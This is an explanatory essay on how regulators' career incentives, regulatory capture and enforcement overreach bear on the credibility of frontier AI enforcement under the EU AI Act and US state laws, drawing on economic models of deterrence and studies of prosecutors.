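# Career incentives of regulators and the credibility of frontier AI enforcement

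## Who enforces rules on frontier AI, and what makes enforcement credible

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For several years they were bound mainly by their own voluntary promises about safety. In 2026, laws in California and then in the European Union gave public officials the power to penalise developers over how they assess, limit and report the dangers of their models.

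Some of the officials who hold these powers will later work for the companies they now investigate, or for the law firms that defend those companies. Others hope for promotion or elected office, and some mostly want to keep their current job. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how such motives affect enforcement. One possible result is regulatory capture, where an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Another is overreach, where officials go beyond what the law or the evidence supports, or pick cases for their publicity. Most of the evidence comes from older fields such as finance, antitrust and data protection. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to AI, because AI expertise is scarce and the companies pay far more than governments do.

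### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattack. The rules apply to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

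Under the European Commission's published text of the Act, Article 91 lets officials demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information they need to judge compliance. If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or have independent experts test it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the procedure, evaluators can be given the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try.

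Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the rules.

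Article 101 caps fines for intentional or negligent violations at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a developer that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than 9 billion euros, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph also notes that the Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas national authorities enforce the EU's data-protection law.

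Developers have some protection against mistaken or overeager enforcement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, let the developer see its file. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time that litigation takes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

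The AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these talks as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve for when talks are not enough. This leaves a lot to the judgement of Commission officials, who have to decide when a dialogue has failed, whether an offered commitment is good enough, and whether a large fine is worth the fight.

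### Three state attorneys general

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Three states have passed their own, beginning with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main requirements: developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents, and they must not retaliate against whistleblowers. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will find and limit the worst dangers. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, as an analysis for the California Legislature explains.

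New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern, and in all three states the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The news site PYMNTS expects document-heavy reviews from the office because the department has a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations. Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. The firm's earlier summary, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, describes California's penalties.

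| Law | Who can seek penalties | Maximum civil penalty | In force from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Latham & Watkins; Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; court orders to stop or change conduct | 1 January 2027 | PYMNTS; Pozza and colleagues |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Latham & Watkins |

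In December 2026, only the European Commission and the Attorney General of California can penalise a frontier developer under a law written for that purpose.

California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to a second analysis for the California Legislature. New York also reduced its penalties, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

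Enforcement in each state also depends almost entirely on the attorney general's office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California has no such express bar, but the only private suits it clearly authorises are by employees whose employer retaliated against them for speaking up. If an attorney general decides not to act against a developer, hardly anyone else can bring the case.

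### Bodies that test models but cannot compel

This list omits two better-known institutions, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026). The June 2026 federal framework for early access to models is also voluntary. The UK institute works similarly. Both have strong technical staff, but neither can demand access to models or fine a company that refuses.

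The US government also has blunter tools outside AI safety law. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, CSIS reports.

### What makes a threat of punishment work

Enforcement is credible when firms expect a penalty if they break the rules and none if they comply, and both expectations matter equally. A high maximum fine alone does not give a company a reason to obey.

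Suppose that complying costs a developer an amount C, which covers the safety tests, the extra staff and the delay to a release. Let F be the penalty. Let q_v be the chance that the agency penalises the developer if it violates the rules, and q_c the chance that the agency penalises it even though it complies. A developer that complies should expect to pay C + q_c × F. One that violates saves C and should expect to pay q_v × F. Complying is the cheaper choice when

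C < (q_v − q_c) × F

This rearranges a result in *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of enforcement by Polinsky and Shavell (1998). They start from the probability p that officials investigate a firm, and add two chances of error: e1, that officials then let a violator go, and e2, that they penalise a firm that did nothing wrong. So q_v equals p × (1 − e1), q_c equals p × e2, and a violation benefits a firm only if the gain from it exceeds (1 − e1 − e2) × p × F. Both errors lower that threshold, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png (1986). Letting violators go weakens deterrence. Less obviously, so does penalising innocent firms, because a firm that expects a fine either way has little to gain from complying.

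Suppose three different agencies each oversee a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, for which the maximum EU fine is 600 million euros. The probabilities are illustrative and aren't based on measurements of any real agency.

| Agency | q_v | q_c | Expected penalty if it violates | Expected penalty if it complies | Most it would pay to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.30 | 0.05 | €180 million | €30 million | €150 million |
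| Captured | 0.05 | 0.01 | €30 million | €6 million | €24 million |
| Overreaching | 0.50 | 0.40 | €300 million | €240 million | €60 million |

If full compliance costs this developer 100 million euros, it complies under the sound agency and violates the rules under the other two. Judged by fines, the overreaching agency would look toughest, because it collects the most from violators and compliant firms alike. But it gives the developer only 40% as much incentive to comply as the sound agency does, so a large total of fines doesn't prove that a regulator is doing its job.

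In theory, a bigger fine could make up for a bad agency, but the fines needed would exceed the legal ceiling of 3% of turnover. The captured agency would need a fine of 3.75 billion euros, nearly 19% of turnover, to match the sound agency's 150 million. The overreaching agency would need 1.5 billion. A developer that followed every rule would then expect to lose 600 million, and might well keep its models out of the market. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that wrongful penalties discourage useful activity as well as weakening deterrence.

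By the same calculation, with the sound agency's odds, a $1 million fine under the state laws gives a developer reason to spend up to $250,000 to avoid a violation. Even if the agency caught every violator and never made a mistake, that figure would not exceed $1 million. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue will not change its release schedule over such sums. Fines for several violations can add up, and a New York court can order a company to change what it does. But the state laws' deterrent effect depends mostly on the other losses a developer suffers after a public finding, from departing customers, departing investors or later lawsuits. F in the formula should include those losses. In Europe it should also include the cost of a recall, which for a flagship model might exceed the fine.

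The formula assumes that companies care only about average outcomes, not risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that if people dislike risk or feel losses more keenly than gains, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than missed violations do. That would make the overreaching agency worse than it looks in the table.

Henrik Lando of Copenhagen Business School accepts the standard argument only in part, and only for cases where a court misjudges what the defendant did. If officials instead pursue the wrong party for something someone else did, a firm faces that risk whether or not it breaks the rules itself. The risk therefore adds about as much to q_v as to q_c, and the difference between them barely changes. With frontier AI, courts are more likely to misjudge what a company did than to pursue the wrong one. There are few developers and they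 are all well known, so disputes will be about whether a company's risk assessment was adequate or whether it followed its own framework.

Compliance is also usually a matter of degree. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who fear a mistaken finding often take excessive precautions to avoid it. An overreaching agency may therefore lead developers to produce a lot of paperwork in order to look safe, at least where the extra effort visibly lowers q_c. The effort doesn't protect them if fines are more or less random.

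### Where an enforcer's career can lead

Legislators set the maximum for F. The two probabilities depend on officials, who decide which company to question, how long to keep talking and whether a case is strong enough to bring. They also depend on procedure and funding. More investigators mean fewer missed violations, while a higher standard of proof protects compliant firms but lets more violators go. Officials' own career plans may also influence their decisions.

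Regulators who leave government can usually earn the most at a frontier developer, which needs people for its policy, compliance and safety-testing teams. Someone who evaluates models for a government would do nearly the same work there. Agency lawyers have traditionally gone to law firms, whose clients will pay for someone who knows how the agency interprets its own rules. This movement between agencies and the companies they regulate, or those companies' law firms, is usually called the revolving door.

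Promotion matters most to regulators who stay at their agency, and it depends on their superiors' judgement. Elected office is mainly an American career path. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois must win re-election to keep their posts, and they often run for higher office. Civil servants in the European Commission's AI Office have no such path, although the commissioners who lead the Commission are politicians.

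Non-profit organisations and universities pay less than industry, but they hire from the same small pool. A former official who wants to work there benefits more from a reputation for independence than from friends at a developer.

The independent experts whom the Commission can appoint may have no agency career and work from contract to contract. Before appointing one, the Commission must take into account the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The article containing this rule does not limit whom the expert may work for afterwards.

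## The view that enforcers go easy on the firms they regulate

The best-known theory of how officials respond to career prospects is that they end up serving the companies they oversee, even when nobody is corrupt. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He expected this in an ordinary democracy where everyone responds sensibly to what they stand to gain or lose.

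### Large gains for a few, small losses for everyone else

One of Stigler's examples was the US quota on oil imports, which by his figures raised the country's fuel costs by at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy or change their vote to save $25, but the oil companies cared a great deal about the quota. Stigler thought voters would reject it in a direct and informed vote. They never get one, because they elect representatives who decide many issues. If a representative denies favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more willing to grant them.

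Stigler tested the idea on truck weights. In the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, and every state limited how heavy a truck could be. He compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. He also tested the idea on which occupations won licensing laws and when, but more than half of the effects he estimated there were statistically insignificant.

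Most of the industries Stigler discussed wanted more regulation, to keep out competitors. Overlooking a violation is a different kind of favor, but the same logic applies. A fine falls on one company, which will fight it hard, while the benefit of deterrence is spread thinly over everyone the company might have harmed. The imbalance could be especially large for frontier AI because there are few developers, and the worst harms the new laws address haven't happened yet, so there are no victims of those harms to complain.

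Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought preaching to the commissioners was useless. To get a different commission, the country would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also wrote mostly about parties and legislators, and said little about how an industry's influence reaches the official handling a particular case. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the models that economists later built to fill this gap. A central one has three levels: a government, an agency and a firm. The agency knows things about the firm that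 the government doesn't, so it can help the firm by not reporting them.

### The implied job offer

Suppose an official has a borderline case against a developer. Going easy raises the chance that the company will later hire the official by an amount h. Over a career, the job is worth W more than staying in government. There is a chance d that a superior, a journalist or a court finds out that the official went easy, which would cost the official L in lost promotion, dismissal or reputation. An official who cares only about money and career goes easy when

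h × W > d × L

If the job is worth an extra $2 million and leniency raises the chance of getting it by five percentage points, the expected gain from leniency is $100,000. If the chance of discovery is 2% and the official would then lose $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000. These figures are invented, but the chance of discovery is probably small for much of the work described above. When the AI Office ends a compliance dialogue or accepts a developer's commitments, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer persuaded the official or the official was hoping for a job.

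Officials may go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, even if no one at the company mentions one. But the company needs a reason to reward past leniency, since a former official can no longer do it favours as a regulator. The usual explanation is that current officials see whom the company hires and have reason to be lenient too. This works for a company that regularly recruits from the agency, but much less well for one that does so once a decade.

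A bigger uncertainty is whether h is positive. Employers might prefer the officials who built the toughest cases, because those officials have shown skill and know the rules. In that case h is negative, and higher industry pay makes officials stricter. Researchers have tested this mainly on financial regulators, and a later section describes the results.

Stigler made a similar argument about politicians. He guessed that legislative leaders received much of their pay outside politics, and that this helped explain why so many of them were lawyers. Every business needs lawyers, so hiring a congressman's law firm is an easy way to pay the congressman.

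### Dependence on the firm for information

An official with no interest in an industry job may still go easy on a company, because most of what the official knows about it comes from the company itself. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, describes this problem in finance, where firms know more than their regulators do, so regulators can't work without constant contact with the firms' staff. The report adds that it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

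The company decides which test results to volunteer and how to present them. If the agency can't repeat the tests, its staff must either accept the company's account or allege a violation they can't prove, and most will accept the account. Staff also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company's engineers, who might otherwise answer only the questions the law requires them to answer.

Companies can also give regulators too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions. American administrative law requires the agency to consider all of them.

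The Commission's power to demand documents and test models should reduce this dependence, but its officials still have to know what to ask for and how to interpret what they get.

### Shared outlook and social ties

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators repeatedly relaxed rules in ways that banks wanted. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) doubts that self-interest fully explains this. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public. To explain that belief, Kwak suggests that people are more likely to adopt the views of those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. He calls the result "cultural capture".

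Kwak draws on experiments in psychology and economics. In one, members of a Swiss military training programme trusted people from their own platoon more than those from other platoons, although platoons were assigned at random. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. A banker's salary and reputation might influence people more than a quiz result does.

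Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the bank's existing regulator. Kwak contrasts agencies like that regulator with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment.

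The experiments involve small stakes and made-up groups, unlike a decision about whether a bank holds enough capital. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome, since officials always have other reasons for their beliefs. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he again admits the difficulty of gathering evidence, such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery and similar practices. That seems right, but an idea this hard to test shouldn't be relied on much to explain a particular case.

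### Influence on the rules themselves

An industry can weaken enforcement by persuading legislators to make a duty vague or a penalty small. Enforcement will then look timid however determined the officials are, so counting fines can't distinguish a timid agency from a weak statute. The cuts to maximum penalties in California and New York would fit this pattern, although ordinary legislative bargaining could also explain them.

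Agencies write rules as well as enforce them. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. Kwak reports that the agency received over 2,700 comment letters and that most of the individually written ones opposed the plan. The agency made some changes but kept the core of the plan. Around the same time, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they held. Under the state AI laws, a developer similarly writes the safety framework that it must then follow, and the easiest way to avoid breaking it is to promise little.

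Rules can also favour large companies while doing some public good. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on a later assessment by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the example of drug testing, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. People in AI policy most often have this kind of capture in mind, in which leading developers support strict rules to shut out newcomers. It fits the American state laws poorly, since they exempt developers with small revenues from their heavier duties.

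### What would count as proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

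They think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Some academics look at who gained from a regulation and conclude that the winners must have arranged it. But every regulation benefits someone, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things instead:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
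- deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Few cases come close, and Moss and Carpenter have some doubts even about their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let no new major airline into the American market for decades. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect weak capture is common. In the book's conclusion, they write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme diagnoses.

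Carpenter and Moss's standard is good for accusing an industry of wrongdoing, but too narrow for judging whether enforcement is credible. An official might go easy on a developer in the hope of a job that the company never considered offering. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call that capture, because the company did nothing. Yet a violator would still be less likely to pay a penalty, and developers would notice. Dal Bó's definition is too broad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes it as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which would include a company that talks an agency out of a bad rule.

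### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of capture in AI policy, done before officials could enforce any of the current laws. The researchers carried out 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence.

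The interviewers showed each expert an early version of a table of influence mechanisms and asked which ones mattered in AI policy. The final list has 15.

| Type of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction |
| Shaping incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; withholding or selecting information; information overload |
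| Culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect influence | Influence through academics, private regulators, public relations or the media |

Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10 and control of information in 9. One expert compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Seven experts worried about the status of AI executives and engineers, but none thought regulators identified with the industry the way Kwak describes for banking.

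Some of the experts interviewed didn't see the revolving door as a major problem at the time. Others expected it to become one once there were rules to enforce, partly because few credible experts would refuse an industry job after leaving government. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They said little about enforcement, presumably because there was nothing yet to enforce. The study is therefore a useful record of what informed people feared in early 2024, but only weak evidence about how officials behave.

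Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view and call for policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts, and the other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. They counted 249 instances, and 89 of the articles contained at least one.

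These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appears in 40% of the experts' articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appears in 24% of the experts' articles but 5% of the Reuters ones. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

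The list is also broader than most definitions of capture. It includes "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws. A company can break a law without having influenced the officials who enforce it, and those officials may be about to fine it. Birhane and colleagues say they aren't measuring how much capture occurs or what causes it.

Counts of news stories can show that a tactic exists and which arguments companies use in public. They can also identify prominent people who moved from government to industry, such as Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that in 2023 he lobbied for a change to the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. But the most important evidence for lenient enforcement would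 be cases that officials quietly dropped, and journalists rarely hear about those. Ten reported moves to industry would also be hard to interpret unless we knew how many officials could have moved and whether those who did had treated their future employers differently.

### Companies that want different things

AI companies often disagree about regulation, whereas Stigler could treat the railways as having one interest. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised donations to politicians who opposed what it saw as misguided regulation, while some developers were publicly calling for rules. Given such disagreement, it isn't obvious what an agency serving "the industry" would do.

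The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said a company might support regulation because it sincerely cares about safety, because it wants to look good while a competitor is behaving badly, or because it hopes the law will require what it already does, so that only its rivals have to spend more. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Accusations of capture can also be strategic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that an industry can make them in order to oppose regulation.

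This objection seriously weakens the claim that AI companies will jointly write the rules, but it does less to weaken the claim that enforcers go easy on the firms they regulate. A developer that campaigned for a law still won't want to pay a fine under it. It wants leniency for itself and strictness for its competitors, so disagreement among developers may lead to uneven enforcement, with regulators treating the best-connected companies most leniently.

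Rivals can also help an agency by telling it what to look for. Stigler's own results suggest that organised opposition matters. Livestock farmers were an obvious group of customers with reason to resist higher vet fees, and states with a lot of livestock were slower to license vets. Frontier developers face similar opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens, and these groups might push a regulator to be too harsh.

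### Telling capture apart from other explanations

An agency may be lenient because a company has captured it, but also because it lacks staff or its head fears being sacked. Unlike its rivals, the capture view predicts that officials will be more lenient with companies that are better able to reward or influence them. If the evidence against two developers were equally strong, the same office would be gentler with one that hires many former regulators than with one that hires none. Officials about to join a company would also be gentler with it than their colleagues are. If employers mainly pay for proven skill, those officials would instead be stricter, and if officials mainly fear criticism, the company's hiring wouldn't affect how strict they are.

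A captured agency should also err in favour of established developers, missing many of their violations and rarely penalising them when they have complied. If courts kept overturning its fines against those developers for lack of evidence, that would count against capture and in favour of overreach. Fines against small newcomers would be harder to interpret, because an agency that protects established companies might be harsh with everyone else.

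Which reform would help also depends on the mechanism. A ban on taking industry jobs should make enforcement stricter if officials are trying to get those jobs, but do little if they can't check what developers tell them. In that case the agency needs its own engineers and tests. Neither reform would do much about officials who sincerely share the industry's outlook. Whom the agency recruits, and whom they talk to once they are there, would matter more.

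## The view that enforcers pursue large, visible cases to advance their careers

An official who wants a better job might also try to earn it by being tough. Michael Loucks created a health-care fraud unit at the federal prosecutor's office in Boston and won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer. A year after leaving, he joined the law firm Skadden, Arps and began defending pharmaceutical companies. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) gives his career as a prominent example of this common move.

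Nothing suggests that the Pfizer case was a bad one. But if big cases lead to good jobs, officials have a reason to bring them whether or not the evidence is strong. The official gets credit when the agency announces the case. A weak case may take years to fail in court, and by then the official has often changed jobs. Or the company may settle first, because a settlement can cost less than years of litigation and bad press.

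### Why outsiders reward what they can see

Voters, journalists and law firms can't easily judge how well an official weighed the evidence, so they judge by what they can see. Famous defendants attract press coverage, large penalties are easy to compare, and a novel legal theory can earn a lawyer a reputation among other lawyers. An official who spends six months on a frontier developer's documents, concludes that the company complied and closes the matter may have done better work than one who announces a large fine, but hardly anyone outside the agency can tell.

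Agencies have the same difficulty in showing their worth. Lemos and Minzner (2014) point out in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* that enforcement is meant to prevent violations, but nobody can count violations that never happened. Indirect measures are ambiguous. If an agency finds more violations this year than last, it may have become better at detecting them or worse at preventing them. The size of a fine, by contrast, is public and exact. People with several tasks tend to put more effort into the ones that are easy to measure.

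### How much effort is too much

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) uses a formal model to show that the hope of an industry job can make a regulator perform better. An official who builds the skills that industry pays for also becomes better at regulating. Because the company can't be sure how skilled the official is, the official may also regulate more aggressively to prove it. Che argues that a government may do best to tolerate some collusion between regulators and firms, since it can also strengthen the regulator's motive to work.

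A simpler calculation shows when the hope of an outside job improves enforcement and when it encourages too much. Let e be the effort an official puts into investigations, and let e²/2 measure the burden on the official in long hours and stress. Each unit of effort also brings the official a benefit g within government, from promotion or pride, so the official does best by choosing e = g. If a future employer will also pay w for each unit of effort, the official chooses e = g + w. Suppose each unit is worth s to the public, after subtracting the burden on the companies under investigation. The best level of effort is then e = s, so increasing w helps only until g + w reaches s.

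For example, with g = 2 and s = 5, an official with no outside prospects puts in too little effort. An outside reward of 3 produces exactly the right amount. A reward of 6 raises effort to 8, and the public's gain minus the official's own cost is then no greater than it would be with no outside reward.

This calculation favors the official by treating all effort as alike. Checking the evidence more carefully raises q_v, the chance that a violator pays a penalty, and lowers q_c, the chance that a compliant company does. Pressing for a broader legal theory or a quicker settlement may raise both. If employers reward the size of the penalty without knowing whether the company deserved it, even a modest outside reward can encourage this second kind of effort.

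In *The revolving door*, the law professor Wentong Zheng suggests that officials who plan to sell legal advice later have a further motive, because they will earn more if companies need more of it. They may therefore bring more cases, claim wider jurisdiction, seek higher penalties and prefer flexible standards to clear rules. A duty to assess catastrophic risk "adequately" would give lawyers far more work than a fixed list of tests. Zheng offers this as a possibility for others to test. The obvious weakness is that one official does the work of expanding the market while every lawyer in the field shares the gain. But in a field as small as frontier AI law, the official who wrote the leading decisions might get a good part of the business.

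### Which cases prosecutors choose

Some of the best evidence comes from American federal prosecutors, who can often charge the same drug crimes as local prosecutors and get first choice of cases. Glaeser, Kessler and Piehl (1998) used this overlap in *What Do Prosecutors Maximize?* to study what federal prosecutors want. Their model assumes that prosecutors want both to reduce crime and to build their own skills, and that federal prosecutors can take the cases that teach them most because local prosecutors will handle the rest.

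Two surveys of prison admissions fit the model. Defendants who were richer, better educated, married, white or in well-paid occupations were more likely to end up in federal prison. State prisons received more of the people likely to be difficult prisoners, even though federal prisons are supposed to be better at holding the most dangerous criminals. The published version, *What Do Prosecutors Maximize?* (2000), used 1991 surveys of people in prison for drug crimes and found that those who had hired private lawyers were also more likely to be in federal prison.

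Richer drug dealers may run larger operations that cross state lines, which would make them a sensible federal priority. Because the surveys cover only people in prison, they can't show whether federal prosecutors brought weak cases against prominent people and lost. The study is decent evidence that career motives affect which cases prosecutors take, but not that those cases were unjustified.

In a 2005 study, the economist Richard Boylan followed the careers of 570 US attorneys (the presidential appointees who run the federal prosecutors' offices) who served between 1969 and 2000. About 9% next became federal judges, another 9% took other appointed federal posts, about 8% became state officials or state judges, and 2% won elected office. US attorneys whose offices obtained longer prison sentences tended to get better jobs afterwards, while conviction rates made no clear difference.

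That pattern would worry anyone who fears overreach, since it suggests that severity helps an enforcer's career. Rewarding high conviction rates instead would cause a different problem. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Raghav (2009) note in *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* that a prosecutor can get a high rate by taking only the strongest cases. An enforcer of AI rules whose superiors counted every lost case as a failure would avoid cases that raise hard questions about whether a risk assessment was good enough.

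Assistant U.S. attorneys, who handle most federal cases, also have career motives. Boylan and Long (2005), in *Salaries, Plea Rates, and the Career Objectives of Federal Prosecutors*, found that they take more cases to trial in districts where private lawyers earn more. Boylan and Long's explanation is that the government job in those districts mainly attracts people who want trial experience to help them get private jobs later. Accepting an AI developer's commitments would give such a lawyer no courtroom experience, even if it solved the problem faster than a trial.

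The most recent study of prosecutors suggests that career incentives make them more lenient. Miller and Curry examined how 1,053 federal prosecutors in 16 districts treated 1,588 corporate defendants between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these prosecutors, 460 later went directly into private practice. Their cases had a 37% chance of ending in a dismissal, a decision not to charge or an agreement to drop or postpone prosecution, against 30% for other prosecutors. They also obtained somewhat smaller fines. The difference was clearest when a large law firm defended the company, as one would expect if the prosecutors hoped to work for such a firm. A federal prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while an equity partner at a top firm earns about $1.9 million.

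Miller and Curry control for the district, the year and the area of law, but don't claim to have proved cause and effect, because offices don't assign cases at random. They also think convicting a prominent executive may help a prosecutor rise within government, while a reputation for reasonable settlements may appeal more to law firms. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, thought the "career-making benefits" of convicting senior executives outweighed any leniency caused by the revolving door. Miller and Curry couldn't test that, since their data cover only companies. The new AI laws mainly penalise companies too, so the study is a closer match for frontier AI than the work on drug cases.

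### Agencies that advertise their totals

An agency's staff also gain when the agency looks productive. A larger budget brings more jobs and better chances of promotion. Lemos and Minzner describe how some American agencies keep part of what they collect. Louisiana's attorney general has a fund that can hold up to $10 million from judgments, settlements and fines. Alabama's attorney general can keep some of the money from civil cases, up to half of what the office receives from the state's general fund that year.

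If an agency keeps the penalties it collects, legislators may respond by cutting its ordinary funding, which makes it more dependent on penalties. An office that receives $7 million from the legislature and $3 million from its cases must collect $4 million from cases to keep the same staff if the legislature cuts its funding by $1 million. Research shows that police seize more property when legislators cut their budgets. In 1990 the US Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to bring in more forfeitures because the Justice Department might miss its $470 million projection.

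An agency that sends all the money it recovers to the treasury can still use the totals to impress the people who fund it. In 2012 the federal health and justice departments reported that over three years they had recovered $7.90 for each dollar spent on health-care fraud investigations. Lemos and Minzner think reputation also explains why many agencies announce large penalties and then fail to collect them, since the announcement alone improves the agency's reputation.

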